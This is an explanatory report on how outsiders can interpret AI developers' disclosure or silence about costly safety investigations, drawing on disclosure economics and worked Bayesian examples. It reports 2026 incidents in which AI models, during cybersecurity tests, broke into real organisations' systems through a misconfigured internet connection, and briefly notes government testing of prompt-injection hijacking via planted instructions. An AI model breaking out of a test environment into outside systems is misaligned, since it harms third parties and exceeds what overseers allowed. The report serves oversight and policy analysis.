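# Disclosure of costly safety investigations and what outsiders can infer from them

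## What is a safety investigation, and what can outsiders see of it?

A safety investigation is any effort to find out whether an AI system has a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers of the most advanced systems do much of this work themselves, usually before they release a model, and largely choose how much of it to publish. Everyone else, including regulators, customers, competitors and the public, is an outsider who has to judge the danger from what the developer publishes, or from the fact that it has published nothing.

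Economists have studied how people decide whether to reveal something they know to others who want to know it. In the textbook case, a seller knows the quality of the goods. An AI developer often doesn't know at first what its system can do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues explained in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that general-purpose systems tend to pick up abilities their developers did not intend or foresee, possibly including hacking skills. The developer therefore has to investigate, which costs money. Outsiders are then unsure both what the system can do and what the developer has done to find out.

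### The main kinds of investigation

Automated capability tests are the cheapest to repeat. The developer gives the system a large set of tasks, and a program scores the answers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common format for testing hacking skills, the capture-the-flag challenge. The model gets a fictional scenario, is told that secret information (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 such challenges and later added tests of whether a model can find previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Fixed tests are weak on realism. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, lists benchmarks'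 failure to capture real-world complexity as a main obstacle to good standard tests.

In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional penetration testers probe the system by hand and adjust their approach based on how it responds. They can find things that no predefined test covers. But the result depends on who they are and how much time they have, and a second team may not reproduce it.

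Human trials come closest to measuring whether an AI system makes a person more dangerous, which is the question that matters for misuse. Investigators give some participants the system and others only ordinary sources, such as a search engine, then compare how far each group gets on a task that stands in for the harmful one. These trials are slow and need enough participants to tell a real difference from luck. Trials in biology may also need a laboratory.

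A developer can also search its logs, the records of what its systems did in earlier tests or ordinary use, for events that nobody noticed at the time. This requires no new experiment, but there can be hundreds of millions of records, so in practice AI systems do most of the reading.

Outside organisations can also run any of these. But Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace evaluation by the developer, because the developer's staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than an outsider gets through an ordinary connection.

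### Why a search costs so much and seldom ends

When a system fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Elicitation is the work of ruling out the second explanation by using better prompts, software tools, extra training or more computing time to get the system to show the most it can do.

How testers elicit a model's capabilities can make a large difference to the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models that fail when simply asked a question without tools often succeed in a better set-up. The audit concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't explain how testers elicited them is a claim about one testing configuration.

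All of these techniques use scarce resources. Extra training takes computing time and engineers. Tools have to fit the task, and someone has to read the failed attempts to see whether a trivial problem caused them. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined most closely in 2026, each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. This work also delays the release. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before release, which makes sense only if developers have a reason to cut testing short.

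The effort a test requires depends on whom the developer is worried about. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists four testing methods: fine-tuning (further training on the skill in question), prompt optimisation, connection to tools, and set-ups in which several copies of a model work together. Under the policy, testers should also extrapolate their effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the system. A week of prompting does not imitate what a well-funded group could do with months to spare. The reviewers gave the company 75% on this point and asked for missing details, such as how much computing power the fine-tuning used.

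One successful break-in shows that a system can do it, but a hundred failures don't show that it can't, because an untried prompt or tool might have worked. A developer that stops early therefore has only a lower bound on what its system can do. An investigation's detection power is the probability that it finds a hazard that exists. More elicitation generally raises this probability, but a limited budget is not the only reason it stays below 100%. Testers can miss scenarios they don't think of. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Some faults of AI agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer may also retrain a model or give it new tools after release,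 and the earlier tests then no longer describe the system in use.

### Four facts an outsider may not have

An investigation has a clean result if it finds no hazard, whether or not a hazard exists. Outsiders can easily mistake a developer's silence for a clean result, or for a sign that the developer is hiding a bad one. Silence is consistent with many combinations of four facts: whether the developer looked, how hard it looked, what it found and what it spent. The AI industry had examples of each in 2026.

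A developer's search status is whether it has investigated at all. From April 2026 on, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic published nothing about this until 30 July, for most of that time because neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, knew of the open connection. Anthropic began to review its logs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

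In that case the company later explained its silence. More often, outsiders can't tell whether a company investigated at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of them, according to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies could have tested those models privately, and outsiders can't tell from the count how many they tested. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, observes that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests, so at least some of the 813 models were probably tested without any disclosure.

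A developer may investigate but do it badly. An investigation is overt if outsiders can see that it took place and how thorough it was, and covert if they can't. Anthropic's July review was fairly overt, since the company published the number of test runs it covered, 141,006. But Anthropic had left the search to an AI agent for speed, and it missed a set of relevant records. In August the company found a fourth break-in in those records, dating from January. Anthropic had therefore been silent about the January incident for a few weeks, even though it had searched and had published the size of the search. During that time, neither Anthropic nor readers of the July figure had any way of knowing that the records searched were incomplete. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

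In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during tests that Irregular ran. Google knew by the end of July but confirmed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported on them. By then, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google was one of the only AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google thought the events did not require public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped it. In August, an outsider could not have distinguished Google, which knew of three incidents, from a developer that had investigated and found none. Even after Google confirmed the incidents, it was unclear who had detected them. Qazinform reports that Irregular informed Google,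 while The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected them itself.

Outsiders can sometimes see a safety finding without learning which developer it concerns. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has found high risks in tests of Chinese models, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

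Of all the facts about a safety investigation, outsiders least often learn what the developer spent, even when the developer is open about the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's published assessment "a detailed account of how expensive knowing is" but gives no sum of money. The number of transcripts is a poor guide to the cost. Anthropic first scanned all 481 million for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review only the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The second stage presumably cost far more per transcript, and an outsider cannot work out the total from the counts. If Anthropic had published nothing, outsiders could not have distinguished a search of this size from a quick look at a few hundred transcripts.

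### What a developer can publish

Economists call a report verifiable disclosure if its owner can withhold it but cannot fake it, because others can check it. A test score for a model that anyone can download comes close, since a sceptic can rerun the test. Outsiders can sometimes also supply results that the developer did not report. When CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security. It then measured how often an attacker could hijack the model by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents.

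A developer can prove that it found a hazard much more easily than it can prove that it found none or never looked. If it found a hazard, it can show the record of the system doing the dangerous thing. If it found none, it can show the tests that came out well, but readers have to trust that no other tests came out badly. A developer that never looked has almost no way to prove that.

Much of what developers publish about safety is in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some companies call them model cards or model reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published them for some of their major releases, and each company largely decides how much detail to include.

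Developers also publish safety frameworks, their own policies on which hazardous capabilities they will test for, what level they regard as dangerous and what they will do if a model reaches it. In a framework, a developer promises future investigations but reports no results for any particular model. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practice. So an outsider who reads that a company will test thoroughly still does not know its search status.

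### What a clean result is worth: Bayes' rule

If a developer publishes a clean result, outsiders who believe it can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should reassure them. The rule converts the probability they gave to a hazard before seeing the evidence (the prior) into the probability they should give to it afterwards (the posterior).

This report's running example uses numbers invented for illustration. Before any investigation, outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a hazard is present. A thorough investigation finds the hazard 70% of the time if it is present, and never raises a false alarm.

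Imagine 100 systems of this kind. Twenty have the hazard and 80 do not. The investigation catches 14 of the 20 and misses 6. It also gives a clean result for all 80 harmless systems, which makes 86 clean results in total. Among those 86 systems, 6 are dangerous. In probabilities:

P(hazard | clean result) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.86 ≈ 7%

The numerator is the probability that the hazard exists and the investigation misses it. The denominator is the total probability of a clean result, whether the investigation missed a hazard or the system is harmless. The clean result cuts the probability of a hazard to about a third of what it was. The probability isn't zero because the investigation misses 30% of hazards, and a clean result doesn't distinguish the systems that have them from harmless ones.

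If there are no false alarms, a reported finding raises the probability to 100%. Before the investigation, outsiders can expect a 14% chance of a finding and an 86% chance of a clean result. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by those chances, is the original 20%. Under Bayes' rule, this average always equals the starting estimate, so if one possible outcome would lower the estimate, another must raise it.

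To do this calculation, an outsider needs three of the four facts: that the developer looked, that its search had a 70% chance of finding the hazard if it existed, and that it found nothing. The fourth, spending, is not in the formula. It helps only as evidence for the 70% figure, which outsiders are least able to check.

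## When does silence mean bad news?

Outsiders often have no report to apply Bayes' rule to and must decide what to infer from its absence. Suppose for now that a developer has either already run its tests or never will, so it can only choose what to publish. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, outsiders should treat silence as the worst possible news. Later economists worked out what happens when one of these conditions fails. For AI developers several fail at once, so outsiders can infer much less from their silence.

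### How silence gives a developer away

Suppose systems come in five equally common safety grades, from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest). Each developer knows its system's grade and can either publish proof of it or say nothing. It wants outsiders to think the grade is as high as possible.

If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average grade, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by publishing, so they do. The silent developers now have grades 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, and outsiders who work this out lower their estimate to 2. That gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish. The average among the silent falls to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, so outsiders can infer its grade. Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't have to happen in stages, since everyone can think through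 the steps beforehand.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they should conclude that the box holds exactly six. The same reasoning applies to vague safety claims. If a developer reports only that its model falls below the highest danger level, outsiders should suspect that it reached the second-highest.

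Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product, which he can withhold but not falsify. The buyer can't decide in advance to ignore any report. In every equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

His proof uses the fact that estimates updated by Bayes' rule average out to the prior. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would. If the buyer's opinion were sometimes too high, it would therefore be too high on average, which can't happen to a buyer who reasons correctly. So the buyer's opinion is always what the full data would justify.

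Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable data, and the buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst result reported. Similarly, if a system card covers ten of a developer's forty tests, a reader could assume that the other thirty results are no better than the worst of the ten.

### What the argument assumes

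Unraveling needs all of the following:

- The developer has the information, and outsiders know that it does.
- Whatever the developer publishes is verifiable.
- Publishing costs nothing. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who would have to put a patient through years of medical training to explain his contribution to research on ulcers.
- Every developer gains if outsiders think its system is safer.
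- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, which economists have tested in the laboratory.

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom recognised that this assumption is demanding. He suggested that a more realistic model might make the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue it. Such a model would suit AI developers, because outsiders often don't know whether a developer has looked for safety problems.

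### When publishing is costly

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure. In Verrecchia's model, a manager has information about an asset's value, releases that information if it is better than some threshold, and withholds it otherwise (Zhu 2015, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

To find the threshold, let x be the safety of a system, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Publishing costs the developer an amount c, measured on the same scale. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the threshold T:

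T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

A developer exactly at the threshold T does equally well by publishing or staying silent. If it publishes, it gets credit for its true safety minus the cost of publishing, or T − c. If it stays silent, outsiders assume it has the average safety of all developers below the threshold. When safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent, and outsiders estimate a silent developer's safety at 0.1. Silence is still bad news, but a silent developer no longer has to be the worst. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

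The only cost that matters in this model is the cost of publishing. By the time a developer decides what to publish, it has already paid for its tests and can't get the money back, so an expensive investigation doesn't excuse silence. Smith lists two kinds of publishing cost that could: the expense of producing and verifying the report, and the harm from telling competitors something useful.

The cost of publishing can also make the meaning of silence depend on what other developers do. In the running example, suppose that all developers investigate, that each loses out in proportion to the hazard probability outsiders assign to its system, and that publishing a clean result costs as much as a 20-point rise in that probability. If developers with clean results normally publish them, a silent developer must have found a hazard, so outsiders put the probability at 100%. A clean report lowers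 it to 7%, and that 93-point drop is worth more than the cost of publishing. If nobody publishes, outsiders leave the probability for a silent developer at 20%. A clean report would then lower it by only 13 points, which is too little to justify the cost. Either practice can persist because no developer gains by departing from it alone.

Smith proves that when Verrecchia's model has two equilibria, no firm is worse off in the one with less disclosure, and some are better off. In the example, too, a developer with a clean result does better under the silent custom, where it bears 20 points of suspicion, than under the open custom, where it bears 7 points plus a cost of 20. Developers that found a hazard gain far more from the silent custom. So if publishing is costly enough, an industry can settle into disclosing little even though most of its members have nothing to hide.

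### When full disclosure brings no reward

In the standard argument, a developer that is safer than outsiders think gains by proving it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies settings where this reward is missing. In one example, a buyer faces a single seller. If the buyer proves exactly how much the product is worth to him, the seller charges that amount, and the buyer is no better off than if he had bought nothing.

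In such settings, full disclosure is only one of many equilibria. Ali and colleagues showed that voluntary disclosure can lead to nearly any outcome that some rule for releasing the information could produce, including partial disclosure and none at all. An outsider who sees silence therefore can't assume that the silent party is the worst type.

One of their applications is a negotiation in which one side proposes a policy and the other can only accept or refuse. A developer would be in a similar position if a regulator responded to detailed results by tightening its demands until the release was barely worthwhile. The standard assumption seems closer to the truth when a developer publishes for customers and the public, since it usually wants to look safe to them. But some dangerous abilities are also commercially attractive. A model that can break into computer networks is probably also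 good at programming, and a developer might want investors to know that.

### When the developer may know nothing

A company may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Costs like those in Verrecchia's model explain this poorly. One of Dye's answers was that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

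Managers with bad news can then hide among those with no news, which economists call pooling. Dye later explained in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017) that buyers can no longer assume the worst, because some sellers who disclose nothing have nothing to disclose.

The threshold for this case takes a few lines of algebra. Safety x is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishing is free. A developer has the information with probability q. If it does, it publishes when x is above a threshold T. The silent developers are a mixture:

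- A share 1 − q of all developers have no information. Their average safety is 1/2.
- A share qT know that their system is below the threshold and hide it. Their average safety is T/2.

Outsiders can't tell them apart, so they judge every silent developer by the average of the whole group:

E[x | silence] = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

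T = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

If half of developers are informed, T is 0.41, so informed developers hide the worst 41% of results. If 90% are informed, T falls to 0.24. Even if 99% are informed, T is 0.09, so informed developers can still hide the worst 9% of results. The threshold reaches zero, and unraveling is complete, only when outsiders are certain that every developer has the information.

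The formula also implies that a share √(1 − q) of silent developers have no information to withhold, which is 71% if half of developers are informed and 32% if nine in ten are. Smith adds a result from Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011): of all the rules that informed developers could follow in deciding what to publish, the equilibrium rule produces the lowest average among silent developers. Outsiders who assume that developers publish in their own interest are therefore already as pessimistic about silence as they can reasonably be.

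What outsiders can infer from silence can change when they learn something from another source. Suppose a developer knows that its system rates 0.35 and hides this because the rating is below the disclosure threshold of 0.41. Then a newspaper reports a problem, and outsiders lower their opinion of the developer to 0.2. Publishing the 0.35 would now raise their opinion. According to a summary of Jung and Kwon's article, investors can tell that managers had been withholding information when the managers respond to bad news from elsewhere by releasing something that shows matters are not as bad as people feared. Google fit this pattern when it confirmed the Gemini break-ins after a newspaper report and offered reassurance about safety mechanisms.

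### What silence means in the running example

In the running example, the prior is 20%, the detection power is 70%, and a developer knows only whether its tests found a hazard. Suppose developers publish clean results and hide any hazards they find, and outsiders can't tell who has investigated.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 developers investigate their systems. Of these, 126 find a hazard and say nothing, and the other 774 get clean results and publish them. The 100 developers that never investigated are silent too, and 20 of their systems have the hazard. In total, 146 of the 226 silent developers have a system with the hazard, so the probability of a hazard given silence is about 65%.

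If only half of developers investigate, the same calculation gives 30%. That is not far above outsiders' initial 20%, even though every developer that found a hazard has hidden it. If all developers investigate, the calculation gives 100%.

No developer in the example has a reason to behave differently, because publishing helps a developer with a clean result and would hurt one that found a hazard. In the teaching note *Information Disclosure*, Georgiadis derives the same pattern for sellers who may or may not know whether their product is good or bad.

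An outsider therefore needs to estimate how likely a developer is to have investigated. For companies in general, Smith suggests asking whether managers plainly have the information. If they do, disclosure costs are the more likely explanation for silence, but if investors can't be sure, Dye's model may fit better. Among AI developers, one that has promised in its safety framework to test every major model for biological risks, and has published such results before, probably has a result for its newest model. If that result is missing, the silence is stronger evidence of danger than silence from a company that has never published a safety test, though the second company may still be the more dangerous one.

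### Innocent reasons for withholding results

The calculation assumed that developers publish every clean result. In practice they may have good reasons not to, in which case some developers who stay silent have clean results.

The details of a test can be dangerous. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government bodies that test AI, points out that some test sets contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. These risks can justify delaying publication as well as withholding details permanently, because a weakness is less useful to attackers once the developer has fixed it.

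Publishing a test's questions and answers can also ruin the test, because later models may be trained on them and then score well without being equally good at new tasks. The AAIMES Network argues that evaluators have to hold back a large proportion of a test set to reduce this contamination substantially.

Competition is another reason for silence. Elicitation techniques may also help a rival build a better product, and writing up results takes staff away from the next release. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, gives both explanations for unpublished safety research. It is more about research in general than test results, and its author calls it speculative in places. The essay also reports less innocent motives. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish about a problem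 without also offering a solution. The essay also cites an April 2025 Financial Times article in which former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

The risk of lawsuits can discourage or encourage disclosure. If a developer publishes a clean result and the system later causes harm, the people harmed may argue that the report misled them. If it publishes evidence of a danger, they could use the report in court to show that the developer knew. But Smith notes that managers may also fear being sued for not disclosing news promptly.

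*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats all these motives as a single cost of disclosure that varies at random and that only the sender knows. The cost can be negative, in which case the sender benefits from publishing. Unlike the simpler models, this one predicts that uncertainty about costs can lead some senders to publish unfavourable news systematically. A developer, for example, might do so to gain a reputation for honesty.

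Suppose developers withhold 30% of their clean results for reasons like these. If 900 of 1,000 developers investigate, about 232 more stay silent, and only about 16 of those have the hazard. This brings the total to about 458 silent developers, 162 of them with the hazard, so the probability of a hazard after silence falls from 65% to 35%.

| Share of developers that investigate | Hazard probability after silence if developers publish all clean results | Hazard probability after silence if they withhold 30% of clean results |
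|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 26% |
| 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

The bottom row changes most. Even when outsiders know that every developer has investigated, a moderate amount of innocent withholding lowers the probability from 100% to 40%. Candour about bad news has a smaller effect. If nine in ten developers investigate, all those with clean results publish them and 30% of those that find a hazard publish it, the probability falls only from 65% to 57%.

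Innocent reasons for withholding results keep silence from meaning bad news only if they also lead developers to withhold clean results. Contamination, lack of time and fear of helping rivals can be reasons to withhold results whatever the tests found, but dangerous details are mostly a concern when the tests found a hazard. If developers withheld results only for that last reason, outsiders could infer a hazard from each withheld result, however responsible the motive.

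### Publishing the conclusion and withholding the detail

Most of these reasons justify withholding only part of a report. Evaluators can keep the questions secret to prevent contamination and still publish the score. For hazardous test sets, the AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked the set and perhaps publish artificial examples.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies this approach to biological tests. The Forum is an industry body through which AI developers share safety information. It proposes three levels of disclosure:

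- The public would generally learn the research question, the type of test, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted organisations, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, would also get the detailed methods and the full account of how someone might misuse the model.
- Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets would stay with the developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk. The Forum suggests that information about a weakness could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

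In the running example, publishing conclusions without the details could undo the effect of innocent withholding. If the developers that had withheld 30% of clean results published only their conclusions, the probability of a hazard given silence would rise from 35% back to 65%. Developers that found a hazard would have fewer innocent companies to hide among, and nobody would have released dangerous details.

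Under the Forum's scheme, silence signals bad news only if outsiders can believe a bare conclusion. Unraveling depends on reports that others can check, and the scheme withholds much of the necessary information from the public. This includes the elicitation techniques, on which detection power largely depends. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these techniques to be public but says there was not enough agreement. It suggests that developers could at least publish a rough measure of effort, such as the hours spent. Members of a trusted network could check more, but the public would then have to rely on them to speak up if the conclusion was wrong.

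A second difficulty is that the Forum lets developers disclose more or less depending on the result. If a test uncovers a serious, exploitable weakness, the Forum advises against naming the model, and it warns that even a main finding may be too sensitive to publish. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, a developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If developers followed both practices, readers could often guess the result from the length of the report. That does no harm as long as the report always states the overall risk level. But if developers may withhold that too, a developer with bad news can stay silent and cite security, and outsiders can't tell whether security is the real reason.

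It therefore matters who decides what to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, would give a developer a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluators kept control of the text. The proposal also considers publishing only the fact that an assessment took place, and warns that this might wrongly reassure readers. If outsiders know that an assessment took place and that the developer was free to publish its conclusion, the logic of unraveling suggests that a missing conclusion should worry them more than if they had never heard of the assessment. The exception is an agreement, made before anyone knew the result, to publish no conclusion regardless of what the evaluators found.

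## What if the developer can choose not to look?

So far we have assumed that a fixed share of developers investigate, such as 50% or 90%. But investigations are expensive and mostly voluntary, so the share depends on whether developers expect to gain by investigating. Their expected gain depends on what outsiders infer from silence, which depends on how many developers outsiders think have investigated.

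Suppose that a developer cares only about its reputation. It earns V times the probability that outsiders assign to its system being safe, so a completely trusted system would earn V. An investigation costs c. As in the running example, the prior is 20% and the detection power is 70%. The developer starts out knowing no more than outsiders do, publishing is free, and for now a finding doesn't change the system.

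### When outsiders can't see the search

If outsiders expect nobody to look, they read nothing into silence, and a silent developer earns 0.80V. Suppose one developer secretly looks anyway. It has an 86% chance of a clean result, which it can publish to raise the probability of safety to 93%. If it finds the hazard, it says nothing and still earns 0.80V, because nobody suspects that it looked. Its gain from looking, before the cost, is

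0.86 × (0.93 − 0.80)V ≈ 0.11V

If outsiders expect every developer to look, they take silence as proof that the developer found a hazard, so a silent developer earns nothing. A developer that looks has an 86% chance of earning 0.93V, or 0.80V on average, so the same investigation is worth about seven times as much as before.

When outsiders expect a share q of developers to look, the gain works out at 0.112V / (1 − 0.86q):

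| Share that outsiders expect to look | Probability of safety after silence | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.11V |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20V |
| 90% | 35% | 0.50V |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80V |

If an investigation costs less than 0.11V, every developer looks, whatever outsiders expect. If it costs more than 0.80V, none does. At any cost in between, two patterns are self-sustaining. In one, nobody looks, so outsiders can infer little from silence. In the other, all developers look, and a developer's silence strongly suggests that it found a problem. Outsiders can't tell which pattern an industry is in from the cost, the prior and the detection power alone.

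If looking costs 0.30V, a developer is better off looking only if outsiders expect more than 73% of developers to look. One well-publicised investigation could therefore prompt others by raising that expectation. Anthropic's log review in July 2026, which began after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, would be consistent with this, but Anthropic may simply have learned from OpenAI that such break-ins could happen.

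When every developer looks, each averages 0.80V minus the cost of looking, compared with 0.80V when none look. At a cost of 0.30V, the average falls to 0.50V. A developer benefits from looking only because outsiders expect it, and developers would all be better off if outsiders stopped expecting it. Outsiders would be worse off, because they could no longer identify the 14 hazardous systems that investigations find in every 100.

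The result changes a little if some developers can investigate more cheaply than others. Suppose half of them can look for free and the other half can't afford to look. Those that look receive 0.90V on average and the others receive 0.70V, so the first group gains at the second's expense. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find the same transfer in a model of sellers who can test an asset before selling it. A small developer that can't afford good tests would lose out even if its system were perfectly safe.

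*The Market for Information Intermediaries and Its Effects* (Weksler, 2018) studies a seller who can secretly hire an appraiser and then hide the appraisal. There too, sellers can be willing to pay more for an appraisal when a larger share of them buy one. In a version where sellers always want to sell, they all hire the appraiser and disclose the result if the appraiser's price is low enough.

Weksler's sellers also start with a private hint about what their asset is worth, and those with better hints are the ones who hire. Engineers at an AI company may have similar hunches about a model before testing it formally. If so, developers that don't look have worse systems than average, and silence is a worse sign than the table suggests, even when the developer is hiding nothing.

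### When outsiders can see the search

Now suppose the investigation is overt. A developer that doesn't look keeps its 0.80V, because outsiders can see that it isn't hiding a result. One that looks earns 0.93V if the result is clean. If it looks and then goes quiet, outsiders know why, and it earns nothing. The average is

0.86 × 0.93V + 0.14 × 0 ≈ 0.80V

The expected gain is zero because estimates updated by Bayes' rule average out to the prior. Investigating therefore leaves the developer worse off by its cost, c, on average. So a developer moved only by reputation never looks when outsiders are watching, however small the cost. Economists call this strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because one does better without it.

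DeMarzo and colleagues describe the same contrast. A seller facing a costly test would prefer not to take one if the market could see which test it took. When the market can't see the choice, the seller tests even though testing brings no benefit on average.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) proved a stronger version in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*. In their model, the sender can design any test, with more informative tests costing more, and then decides whether to pay a third party to certify the result. The sender's payoff rises linearly with the receiver's estimate. If the receiver can see the test, the sender learns nothing and certifies nothing in the only equilibrium. If the receiver can't see it, the sender investigates as long as the cost of testing and the certification fee are both low enough and the fee is above zero. The receiver is never better off when it can see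 the test, and is strictly worse off whenever the sender would have investigated with the test hidden.

An example using the paper's formulas shows how outsiders can lose by seeing more. Suppose a system's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so outsiders start with an estimate of 0.5. The fee for certification is 0.25, and the cost of a search is 0.4 times the average squared change in the sender's own estimate. Under covert search, the sender learns only whether safety is above or below 0.5. If it is above, the sender pays for certification and outsiders estimate 0.75. If it is below, the sender says nothing and they estimate 0.25. Their average estimate is still 0.5, but the sender spends an average of 0.15 on fees and searching, which leaves it 0.35.

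The sender would rather not look and get 0.5. Under covert search, outsiders would assume that a silent sender had looked and found bad news, so it would get only 0.25. Under overt search, it can show that it didn't look. Outsiders then learn nothing, and the average squared error of their estimate is four times as large, at 0.083 instead of 0.021. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a consistent earlier result by Henry (2009) that a sender may do extra research when the research is covert, to offset the receiver's suspicion that it publishes selectively.

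The running example matches Whitmeyer and Zhang's model on overt search but not on the effect of publishing costs. In their model, outsiders are worst off when certification is free, because the sender then learns nothing and has its ignorance certified. In the running example publishing is free, yet developers may still all look, because an AI developer has almost no way to prove that it never looked. If it could prove this for less than the cost of an investigation, developers would no longer all look, since each could collect its 0.80V without testing anything.

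A complete public register of safety tests would show which developers had tested their systems, but it would also let the others prove that they had not, which they cannot do now. Whether this reduced testing would depend on how outsiders treated a developer with no entries. If they suspected that it had avoided testing because it expected bad results, they would hold the blank record against it, and it would again have a reason to test. The theorem on overt search does not cover this possibility, because it assumes that the sender starts with no private information.

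Whitmeyer and Zhang also found that a sender who faces any search cost above zero, however small, learns only whether the result is good enough to certify. Finer detail would help the receiver, but the sender gains nothing from it. DeMarzo and colleagues likewise expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate, with a pass mark that is too low, and argue that a regulator could improve matters by raising it. An AI developer with the same incentives would check whether its model falls below a danger threshold but would not measure how close it came.

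### What gives a developer a reason to look

Overt search gains the developer nothing if a finding doesn't change the system and the developer's payoff rises linearly with outsiders' confidence, but neither assumption always holds.

The most obvious reason to look for a hazard is to fix it. Suppose the developer can remove any hazard it finds and can prove that it did. An overt investigation then raises outsiders' average probability of safety from 80% to 94%, because 14 of every 100 systems have gone from dangerous to safe. Even a developer that cares only about reputation gains 0.14V, less the cost of the repair. The gain is smaller if the fix is partial or outsiders doubt that it worked.

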